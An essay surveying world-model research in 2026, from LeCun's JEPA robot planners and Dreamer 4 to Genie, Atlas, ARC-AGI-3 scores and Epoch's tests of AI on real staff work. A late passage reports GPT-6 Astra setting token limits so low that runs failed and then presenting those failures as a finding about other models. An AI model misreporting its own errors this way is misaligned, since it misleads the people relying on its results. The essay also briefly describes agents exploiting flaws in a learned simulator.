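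5. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones similar to them, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, takes a new image and starts again.

V-JEPA 2-AC's cost function measures only the distance to the goal, so it doesn't penalize spilling coffee unless the spill makes the final picture look different. LeCun proposes adding guardrail costs for safety, but V-JEPA 2-AC does not have them.

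Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, and collected no further data there. Given a goal photograph of the arm in a new position, the system moved the gripper to within 4 centimetres of that position in all three tests. Each action could move the gripper at most about 13 centimetres. The system could also pick up an object and place it elsewhere, but a person had to break that task into parts. The planner received photographs of the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination and the final scene. It worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the last for four.

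*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that without those intermediate photographs, given only the final image, V-JEPA 2-AC failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. To move a cup, the arm often has to move away from its final position first. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead rejects this movement because it increases the distance to the goal.

The paper's solution was to add a second predictor that makes longer jumps. It plans a few large steps towards the goal photograph, and the representation it predicts after the first step becomes the target for the ordinary planner. The intermediate goals thus come from the model and not from a person. The comparison also included three vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and usually an instruction in words and output robot movements:

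| System | Form of the goal | Cup moved | Box moved | Drawer opened or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo (VLA) | Photograph | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π₀-FAST-DROID (VLA) | Words | 52% | 18% | Not tested |
| π₀.₅-DROID (VLA) | Words | 68% | 36% | Not tested |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | Photograph | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, two levels | Photograph | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The improvement over one-level planning is convincing because the two versions share the same lower-level model. The advantage over the VLAs is less clear. On the cup, the gap between 70% and 68% is one success in 50 trials, and a photograph of the finished scene gives more exact information than a sentence. The two-level system used about 77 times less robot data than the π models, although its encoder had also learned from a million hours of video. Most of its failures were near misses or errors in judging depth.

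### From New York to Paris

LeCun's usual example of a longer plan is a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The highest level of the agent tries to reduce the distance to Paris, so it plans to get to an airport and take a plane. Getting to the airport becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to go down to the street and take a taxi. Lower levels plan how to leave the office and finally how to move each muscle. Nobody could plan the whole trip in muscle movements. The highest level can plan hours ahead because it leaves out almost all details, such as which taxi will stop.

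This hierarchy was only an idea until recently. In January 2026, *VJEPA* (2026), a theoretical paper about a different model with a similar name, described LeCun's hierarchy as a blueprint with no concrete training objective or learning algorithm. The two-level robot planner followed in April, but both of its levels shared one representation space, so the upper level did not learn to leave out more detail. In October, Zhang and colleagues, including LeCun, trained hierarchies of up to four levels in which each level has its own representation and predicts twice as far ahead as the one below.

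Their clearest success was with a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze. A three-level model reached the goal in 73% of trials, compared with 18% for a one-level model, and used less computation. The upper levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, as LeCun had predicted. A hierarchy whose levels shared a single representation did only about half as well as the three-level model, so the more abstract representations seem to have helped.

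The abstraction appeared only when some things in the data changed much faster than others, as the robot's legs do compared with its position. The researchers found little of it in the object-handling simulations. In Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, planning with three levels performed badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples. With DROID, the researchers compared the planned movements with those of a human operator, but no robot carried out the plans. They named a test on a physical robot as the next step.

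A simple version of the hierarchy now exists, but it is still far from being able to plan the trip to Paris. If the lowest level predicts a tenth of a second ahead and each level doubles that span, reaching eight hours takes about 18 more levels. Multiplying the span by ten each time would reduce this to six, but each level would have a much harder prediction to make. The trip also involves uncertainty about traffic and flights, and the planners in these experiments evaluate only one future for each plan. Evaluating more is hard, as LeCun's 2022 paper explains, because a plan of *t* steps has *k*ᵗ possible outcomes if each step can turn out in *k* ways. With three possibilities per step, a ten-step plan has 59,049 outcomes.

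### Smaller models and the return of the policy

Most of the other results come from small simulated tasks. DINO-WM combines a frozen image encoder, pretrained on more than 100 million images, with a predictor that learns the effects of actions. On Push-T, it succeeded in 84% of trials when the goal was 25 time steps away, 55% at 50 steps and 17% at 75. The two-level planner raised these figures to 89%, 78% and 61%.

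LeWorldModel showed that a JEPA can also learn its encoder and predictor together, directly from pixels, without complicated protection against collapse. Its loss is the prediction error plus 0.1 times SIGReg. The model has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks. It beat DINO-WM on Push-T and on moving a two-jointed arm, and lost to it slightly on handling a cube. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. On the easiest task, moving between two rooms, it lost to both DINO-WM and PLDM. The researchers suspect this was because SIGReg forced the model to spread its representation of a very simple world across far too many dimensions.

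Maes and colleagues also tested what the model had learned about physics, using a method from research on infants. They altered recordings so that an object jumped to another place, then measured how far the next frame was from the model's prediction. The error rose sharply after these jumps, but much less when an object changed colour. LeCun says that V-JEPA, too, has learned "some level of common sense", citing *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) by Garrido and colleagues. Detecting impossible events is useful, but it is easier than predicting how far a tray can tilt before the glasses on it slide.

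The largest recent gains came from adding a policy. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder, a world model and a policy together, with about 17 million parameters in all. (Nvidia researchers gave a different model the same name that month.) The policy proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts where they lead, and the planner adjusts them to end nearer the goal. This is very close to LeCun's suggestion that a policy should supply the planner's first proposal. Compared with LeWorldModel, which starts from random actions, LeWAM raised success from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on four tasks with goals 100 time steps away.

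These figures all come from simulation, and much of the improvement may have little to do with planning. Planning added 14.7 percentage points on Push-T, but LeWAM's policy succeeded 86.7% of the time across four tasks without it. The policy goes directly from state to action, which LeCun criticizes LLM agents for doing.

On physical robots, Fu and colleagues tested only the policy. They gave each system 30 attempts at each of three tasks, which included stacking rolls of tape and moving a T-shaped block:

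| System | Successes in 90 attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, which has no world model | 35 | 38.9% |
| LeWAM | 30 | 33.3% |
| π₀.₅ (VLA) | 26 | 28.9% |

With so few attempts, chance could easily account for these differences. LeWAM is much smaller than the VLA and used one-thirteenth as much computation per decision, which matters on a robot. But the experiment does not show that learning a world model made the robot better at its tasks.

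Combining planning with a policy also helps protect against errors in the world model. A planner that searches freely will sometimes find an action that looks excellent only because the model is wrong about it. In the Nvidia paper, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that planning worked better when the search covered only the kinds of actions that a trained policy would produce. A trained network can also make planning faster. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), the hierarchical planner begins with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. WARP-JEPA replaces those rounds with a single set of proposals from a trained network and picks the best. Restricting the search makes planning safer and faster, but less able to find solutions that nobody demonstrated, which is planning's main advantage.

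### How far along the path

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to develop this approach. In April, LeCun said the company aimed to build agents that can understand any system, reason in long chains and do new tasks without training. His slides gave no results for jet engines, one of his intended applications. As of September, the company had disclosed little about its own systems. The October paper on hierarchies gives a better idea of its progress, since all five authors list AMI as an affiliation.

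The published results support the fairly modest claim that a JEPA can learn a model of the physical world from video and a little robot data, and that a robot can use this model to plan a few seconds of movement in a room it has never been in. This is real progress by LeCun's definition of intelligence as fast learning. Within a year, the success rate for picking up and placing a cup from a single photograph rose from zero to 70%.

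The results do not yet show that these models can handle variety. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports one of the best scores so far, 95.2% on 20 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, but the success rate fell to 56.5% when the simulator varied the scenes at random. Training the model on 50 tasks instead of 20 lowered its score on the original 20 in varied scenes further, to 49.9%. A general learner should benefit from wider experience, but this model did not, although a larger one might. LeWAM needs separate training for every task and every type of robot.

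It is also unclear how much JEPAs would gain from more data. When Assran and colleagues increased the number of training videos from 2 million to 22 million, average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by one percentage point. More parameters, longer training, and longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to four points, for a final accuracy of 88.2%. The scores were already high and had little room to improve, so the small gains are weak evidence of a limit. However, developers of language models found that a much larger model gains abilities that a smaller one of the same kind lacked, and nobody has shown this for JEPAs.

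There is very little evidence for LeCun's stronger claim that this approach, and not language models, is the path to human-level AI. JEPA robots have done about as well as robots that use other methods, and no JEPA has proved a theorem or written a useful program. V-JEPA 2 can answer questions about a video, but only after researchers connect it to a language model. That combination did well, scoring 84% on one test of video understanding, which suggests that the two approaches may turn out to be parts of the same system.

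## World models that generate what will be seen

LeCun's world models leave out most of what a camera records. Other researchers build models that predict the images themselves, so that a person can look at the predicted future or an AI agent can practise in it. Google DeepMind and World Labs, a company founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, take this approach. Both agree with LeCun that intelligence needs more than text. Hassabis said that a truly general AI "clearly needs to understand the physical world", according to TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025). They disagree with LeCun about whether generating images is a good way to acquire that understanding.

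### Practising in a dream

The modern version of the idea comes from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, who built on work that Schmidhuber had begun in 1990. Their agent for playing video games had three parts:

1. A vision network compresses each frame into 32 or 64 numbers. It learns to do this by trying to rebuild the frame from them.
2. A memory network predicts the next set of numbers from the current set and the agent's action.
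3. A controller chooses the action. In a car-racing game it had only 867 parameters, while the other two parts had nearly 4.8 million.

The racing controller averaged 632 points when it received only the vision network's output. It averaged 906 when it also received the memory network's internal state, which carries information about what is coming. The game counts as solved at an average of 900.

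In a second game, based on Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs. This time the controller trained entirely in a "dream", in which the memory network predicted each new scene and whether the player had died. The best controller survived for about 1,100 time steps in the actual game, which counts as solved at 750.

Earlier controllers had learned to exploit errors in the dream. They found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting, or that put out fireballs as they formed. Ha and Schmidhuber made this harder by making the dream less predictable. Their memory network gives a probability distribution over possible next scenes, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the program draws from it:

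| Temperature | Survival in the dream | Survival in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the dream never fired, so the controller survived for close to the maximum of 2,100 steps. In the actual game, it did slightly worse than an agent acting at random, which survived for 210 steps. When LeCun's planners search freely, they also risk finding plans that work only in the model.

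### Dreamer 4 and the diamonds

Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed this method further in a series of agents called Dreamer, which train vision and memory together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. The third version was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). But it had to play the actual game for 100 million steps, or about 58 days at normal speed, and a physical robot could do a lot of damage if it trained for that long.

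In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, on Minecraft without having it play the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing. Its world model first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. A policy then learned to imitate the players, while the network learned to predict rewards. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning.

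The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each in a new world, prompting it through the intermediate tasks. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond. The agent's success rate is very low, but Dreamer 4 was the first agent to find a diamond after learning only from recordings. A VLA that learned from the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, although it started from a language model pretrained on far more data. In this game, at least, learning to predict video was better preparation for acting than general training on text and pictures.

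Dreamer 4 also needed few recordings that included actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model kept 85% to 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on the measure of image accuracy. V-JEPA 2 likewise combined a lot of ordinary video with a little robot data, so the two camps largely agree on where the data should come from.

LeCun's agent uses its finished world model to search for a good plan each time it acts, whereas Dreamer 4 uses its model in advance to train a policy on imagined experience, then acts from that policy. Brooks objects to extracting a world model from a video game, because the game's code already contains one.

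### Worlds made frame by frame

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate a scene that a person can move through. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) starts from a written description and produces 24 frames a second. It computes each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the user's latest input. It uses no game engine and stores no three-dimensional map. If the user looks away from a tree and back, the tree is still there because the network can use frames from up to a minute before.

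Its successor, Genie 4, appeared in October 2026. It adds sound, and users can change the weather or introduce characters by typing. A Gemini language model breaks complicated requests into steps and monitors the scene as it unfolds, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* (Gangwar, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports that objects can still change or drift and the model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction.

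World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that tracks space more closely. Atlas takes in text, images, video and three-dimensional data, and assigns each image a position in space. A user can then specify a camera path, and Atlas generates up to a minute of video along it. Rubloff reports in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas* that it can also produce an explicit three-dimensional scene as Gaussian splats, which are clouds of soft, coloured blobs.

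Atlas invents whatever its input images don't show. In one example, it received a single photograph of a garden and generated an aerial view in which the garden was accurate but the surroundings were imaginary. Adding a second photograph corrected the neighbouring cottage, and a third corrected the main house. Atlas's knowledge of how places look is impressive, but moving a camera doesn't change the scene, and a robot also has to know what will happen when it pushes something.

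### Does generating images blur the future?

LeCun argues that a network which predicts images will average over the possible futures. Take the car approaching a fork again, and suppose it will end up at −1 if it goes left and at +1 if it goes right, with equal probability. If the network must give a single answer *p*, and the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty is

½(*p* + 1)² + ½(*p* − 1)² = *p*² + 1.

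This is lowest at *p* = 0, between the roads. In a video, the result would be a faint smear of two cars.

The argument is correct for networks trained in this way, but Dreamer 4 and Atlas are diffusion models, which generate one possible future at a time. In the version that Hafner and colleagues describe, training mixes a real example *x*₁ with random noise *x*₀:

*x*[*τ*] = (1 − *τ*)*x*₀ + *τx*₁.

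The network *f* learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real example, *x*₁ − *x*₀. To generate something new, the program starts from pure noise (*τ* = 0) and takes *K* steps of size *d* = 1/*K*:

*x*[*τ* + *d*] = *x*[*τ*] + *f*(*x*[*τ*], *τ*)*d*.

At the fork, a perfectly trained network's best guess about where the car will end up is tanh(*τx*/(1 − *τ*)²). If the noise happens to be 0.4 and the program takes four steps, the calculation goes as follows:

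| *τ* | Current value *x* | Best guess about the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | |

The network begins with the average, as LeCun would expect. But the noise was slightly to the right of centre, and each step strengthens that bias until the car ends up on the right-hand road. Starting from −0.4 would put it on the left-hand road. A single large step would put it at 0, which is the blur LeCun describes. Hafner and colleagues saw a related effect when they cut the number of steps from 64 to 4. A standard measure of error in video quality rose from 306 to 875, and a training method designed for large steps reduced it to 329.

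The objection now applies at least as well to LeCun's own robot models. Most of them leave out the extra input *z* that would select one future, so when the future is uncertain they predict something like an average of the possible representations.

LeCun's other complaint, that predicting every detail wastes capacity, still applies to diffusion models. According to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, LeCun points out that people who imagine a glass breaking don't work out where each splinter will land. Hafner replied that Dreamer 4 learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. The model does compress each frame before predicting the next, but the compressed version has to contain enough information to redraw the frame, including the pattern on a tablecloth, whereas a JEPA can discard the pattern.

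Training a network to redraw the whole scene also has an advantage. Zhang and colleagues' JEPA discarded the robot arm it was supposed to control, an error that this training would have penalized. But the penalty depends on how much of the picture an object fills, so small but important things can still disappear. Ha and Schmidhuber found, for example, that their vision network did not always get the number of monsters right.

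### Looking right and being right

Li separates these abilities in World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). A renderer produces images that look right, a simulator produces a physically accurate scene, and a planner produces actions. Li classes Genie 3 and an earlier World Labs model as renderers, and warns that renderers "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". World Labs is trying to build simulators, so the ranking suits its business, but tests of video models support the distinction.

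Motamed and colleagues (2025) tested how well video models predict physical events in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 events, such as collisions and flowing liquids, twice each from three angles. Each model received the start of a clip, or a single frame, and had to generate the next five seconds. The researchers then compared where, when and how much things moved in the generated and real footage. A score of 100% meant that the generated clip matched the real one as closely as the two real recordings matched each other. The best model scored less than a third of that. OpenAI's Sora produced the clips that were hardest to tell from real footage, yet it had one of the lowest scores for physics.

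Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to Genie 4. But because they showed a gap between appearance and physics, tests of newer systems should measure the two separately. Hassabis has suggested judging a world model by whether it can generate a consistent and believable world, but a model could pass that test with water that looks real and flows wrongly.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause by training video models on simple simulated motion, such as balls moving and colliding, so they knew exactly which laws the models had to learn. The models predicted well within the range of their training examples and failed outside it, and making them larger did not fix this. The models seemed to copy the most similar example instead of applying a general law. For a robot, this would be tolerable if the training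 data covered nearly every situation it meets.

Both experiments tested whether a model can predict what happens next, but a robot needs to predict what will happen if it makes a particular movement. If a hand reaching for a cup picks it up in almost every training video, a model can predict such videos well by always showing the cup rise, even when the hand misses.

A similar error occurred in Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft. After a person had placed a few blocks, Oasis filled in large structures that nobody had built. Hafner and colleagues measured this kind of error by having a person attempt 16 tasks inside different models, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player could complete 14 of them in Dreamer 4, 5 in the larger version of Oasis, and none in another model, Lucid. Dreamer 4's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds. The test was small, but it was right to measure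 whether the models responded correctly to a player's actions.

Two choices in its training probably helped. The researchers did not train the world model to predict from selected successful clips, which would have made its predictions too optimistic. They also hid the agent's current task from the part of the network that predicts the future, so that being given the task of mining iron could not itself make iron appear in the predicted future.

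Google DeepMind's robotics demonstration with Genie 4 is harder to interpret. The language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for the robot, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the video. If a caption describes the gripper lifting a cup, the video may show the cup rising because of the caption. An engineer could not then use the video to predict whether a given set of motor commands would lift a real cup.

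### The same robot, data and tasks

A fair comparison of the two approaches would count each one's successes using the same robot, recordings, tasks and computing budget. Assran and colleagues came fairly close in their 2025 paper on V-JEPA 2. They compared it with Cosmos, a diffusion world model from Nvidia, which they trained further on the same collection of robot videos. Both systems controlled the same kind of robot arm and planned towards photographs of the goal.

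The arm picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 50% with V-JEPA 2-AC, but never managed either with Cosmos. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action, while Cosmos took about four minutes, even though it evaluated only a tenth as many candidates.

This is good evidence for LeCun's claim that generating images is a wasteful way to plan. It is weaker evidence that generative models understand less about the world, because Cosmos had fewer candidates to choose from and LeCun's colleagues ran the test. Generation has become much faster. Dreamer 4 produces 21 frames a second on a single chip, and an agent that practises in advance doesn't have to generate video when it acts.

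Dreamer 4 has not had a comparable test on a robot. Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on robot videos and let people steer the imagined arm, which picked up objects and flipped a bowl, but they did not use what the model had learned to control a physical robot. The obvious next experiment is to train a policy inside such a model and compare it with a V-JEPA planner on the same cup and box. Other tasks should depend on a small visible detail, such as a hairline crack in a plate, or have a busy, changing background. If LeCun is right about wasted capacity, the generative model should trail the V-JEPA planner most clearly on the tasks with a busy background.

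## The view that language-trained models can reach general intelligence without bodies

LeCun, Li and Hassabis all think that general intelligence requires more than text, but many of the people who built the leading language models expected text to take a machine most of the way to it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave their best-known argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

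### What it takes to predict text

Patel had asked whether a network that learns to predict what people write could ever do more than match them. Sutskever answered that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. Text contains statistical patterns because people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and because the world they write about works in particular ways. Compressing all those patterns into one network, he argued, requires learning what causes them.

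Suppose, for example, that the training text contains "347 × 29 = 10,063". A network that can only estimate the size of the answer might spread its probability evenly over 10,000 numbers, which gives a penalty of −ln(1/10,000), or about 9.2. A network that can multiply might give the right answer a probability of 0.9, which gives a penalty of about 0.1. No network has room to store every product, so eventually it can lower the penalty further only by learning multiplication. The same reasoning applies to a sentence about a full cup on a tilting tray, although the text specifies what happens next much less exactly.

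Sutskever thought such a network could even surpass the people it learned from. Someone could ask it what a person with exceptional insight would do, even if no such person exists, and it might extrapolate the answer from its knowledge of ordinary people.

The argument also counters part of the embodied objection, because people have written down much of what they learned by acting. Recipes, repair manuals, accident reports and laboratory notebooks record which actions led to which results. A model can learn from them, without acting itself, that a pan of hot oil flares up when someone pours in water.

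Much depends on how well a network predicts text. A perfect predictor would have to model whatever affects the text, but real networks are imperfect, and a network can keep reducing its prediction error for a long time with shortcuts that fail on unusual cases. Researchers have to examine a particular network to find out what it has learned. Training on text also puts little pressure on a network to learn things that nobody writes down, such as how a wet plate feels just before it slips.

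Sutskever later became more critical, telling Patel in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people". He accepted that evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving, but argued that it can't have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Because people still learn those from far fewer examples than a model needs, he inferred that they have a better method of learning. His argument resembles LeCun's complaint about how slowly machines learn, but a better learning method wouldn't necessarily require a body.

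### Models that see and act

The leading models of 2026 take in text and images and act through software tools. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, can fill in online forms, update customer records, install software and fix problems that appear on the screen. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

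Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks also gives these models experience that text cannot provide. Over millions of attempts, a model learns which of its own tendencies lead to failure, something it could not learn from programs written by people.

If all this is granted, the complaint that these systems only read no longer holds. In Brooks's terms, they are situated but still not embodied. A screen usually shows an exact state that stays the same until the next click, whereas a hand holding a cup of coffee has to keep adjusting its grip as the coffee moves.

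The embodied objection therefore still applies to physical work. People who expect AGI without bodies deny that it also applies to intellectual work, which is often all that their definitions of AGI cover. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition that covers only intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this definition excludes most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them.

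### Three results in mathematics

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence that a machine can reason well without a body. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that a suitable grid came close to the maximum, but the model showed that other arrangements can give more such pairs when *n* is large. According to Williams, this was the first time an LLM had resolved even a somewhat famous problem.

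The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed six months later. Few people expected it so soon. Williams notes that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If he was right, the proof contains important new ideas, but it is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet tell what they are. It is also unclear how much of the thinking was Claude's and how much was Alpöge's.

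The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from July or earlier, is much easier to understand. The conjecture goes back to 1939 and concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to another point. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point, comes from the four partial derivatives:

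(1 × 1) − (2*y* × 0) = 1.

The determinant is 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes this one. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it. A nonzero determinant guarantees that a map can be undone close to any given point, but the hard question is whether it can be undone everywhere at once.

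Anthropic's model Fable helped find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The map's Jacobian determinant is constant, but the map sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The conjecture also fails in every higher dimension, because the map can be extended to leave the extra coordinates unchanged. The counterexample does not settle the two-dimensional case.

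Checking the counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and substituting the points, but finding it is much harder. A polynomial of degree 5 in three variables has up to 56 coefficients, so a map of three such polynomials has up to 168. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3¹⁶⁸ possible maps, or about 10⁸⁰. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) wrote that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

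This result is good evidence that a model trained mostly on text can discover something new. No text contained the map, so the model could not have copied it, and something had to guide the search towards it. The result is much weaker evidence that such a model can decide which questions are worth asking, because mathematicians had posed the question and defined exactly what would count as an answer.

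### Puzzles without instructions

LeCun measures intelligence by how well a system handles new tasks. Mathematics is a poor test of this because a model can prepare by reading centuries of it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a better test, a benchmark designed by the ARC Prize Foundation that consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games use no language and no outside knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects and counting.

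The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that presses every button until something works will score poorly. People could solve all the games in the foundation's tests, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard test setup and 99.9% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with an adapted setup in November, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard setup in a review of that model, and gives Fable's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

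| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's list of results, and is presumably also from an adapted setup.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the software around the model. That is true in the sense that the software supplies memory, but the model still has to work out the rules. A person playing the same game also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The lower score suggests that Astra is bad at deciding what to write down. A system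 learning a job over several months would need that skill.

The results also bear on LeCun's claim that LLM agents can't predict the effects of their actions. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, and the test cost $48,090. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and solved the games in fewer moves, which lowered the cost to $26,098. Longer reasoning evidently replaced some of the trial and error. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's rules in its own compact notation and used these notes to track the game and plan. In one game, it recorded which way a hub was facing and how long several mechanisms were. Such a written model is a world model in Craik's sense, at least for a world with simple rules.

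The games are still much simpler than a kitchen, because nothing happens between turns and every move has an exact result. They also cover a narrow range of tasks, while LeCun wants to measure how wide a range a system can learn quickly. ARC Prize itself defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, and a perfect score on grid puzzles doesn't show that a system has that ability.

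A further doubt is that developers may have trained their models on similar games, which would make the real games less unfamiliar. The benchmark had been public for about six months before the score jumped. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the winner of ARC Prize's own ARC-AGI-3 competition, scored 72.56% with a system that anyone can run offline. Systems built for such a contest don't have to be generally intelligent, so the puzzles may not require general intelligence.

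In two smaller models, skill at one kind of abstract puzzle brought little ability at another. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of fixed visual puzzles, but only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55% on the same two benchmarks. The largest models do well on both, but the scores alone don't show whether that comes from a more general ability or from broader practice.

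### Work without an answer key

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, responded to the September score in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was pleased that Astra built symbolic world models, which he had recommended for nearly a decade. But he wrote that success at ARC-AGI did not prove AGI, and he expected Astra to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. After the Riemann proof, Williams similarly suggested that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

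Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

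*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives examples of mistakes AI models made. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still drew a chart with far too much information. The AI models did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearly defined.

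In November, Hong repeated the exercise with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that having them grade their own work would not solve the problem.

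The finding that no model passed any task makes the models look weaker than they are. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. When Epoch drops a task because a model can do it, the remaining set becomes harder. The failures are still important because the same models had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 also roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results but differ by 17 points on real work, so the index doesn't capture whatever causes that gap.

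AI agents show the same weakness in paid freelance work, though they are improving rapidly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent's work on a real project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

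Marcus's prediction was right about the state of AI in November, but that doesn't make the embodied view right. It's hard to see how handling cups would help a model notice that it had set a token limit too low. Physical experience might well help with some of the freelance projects, such as those in architecture, three-dimensional design and animation. A missing model of the physical world would be a plausible explanation if models stayed poor at these spatial projects while improving at data analysis and web design, but not if they improved at all of them together.

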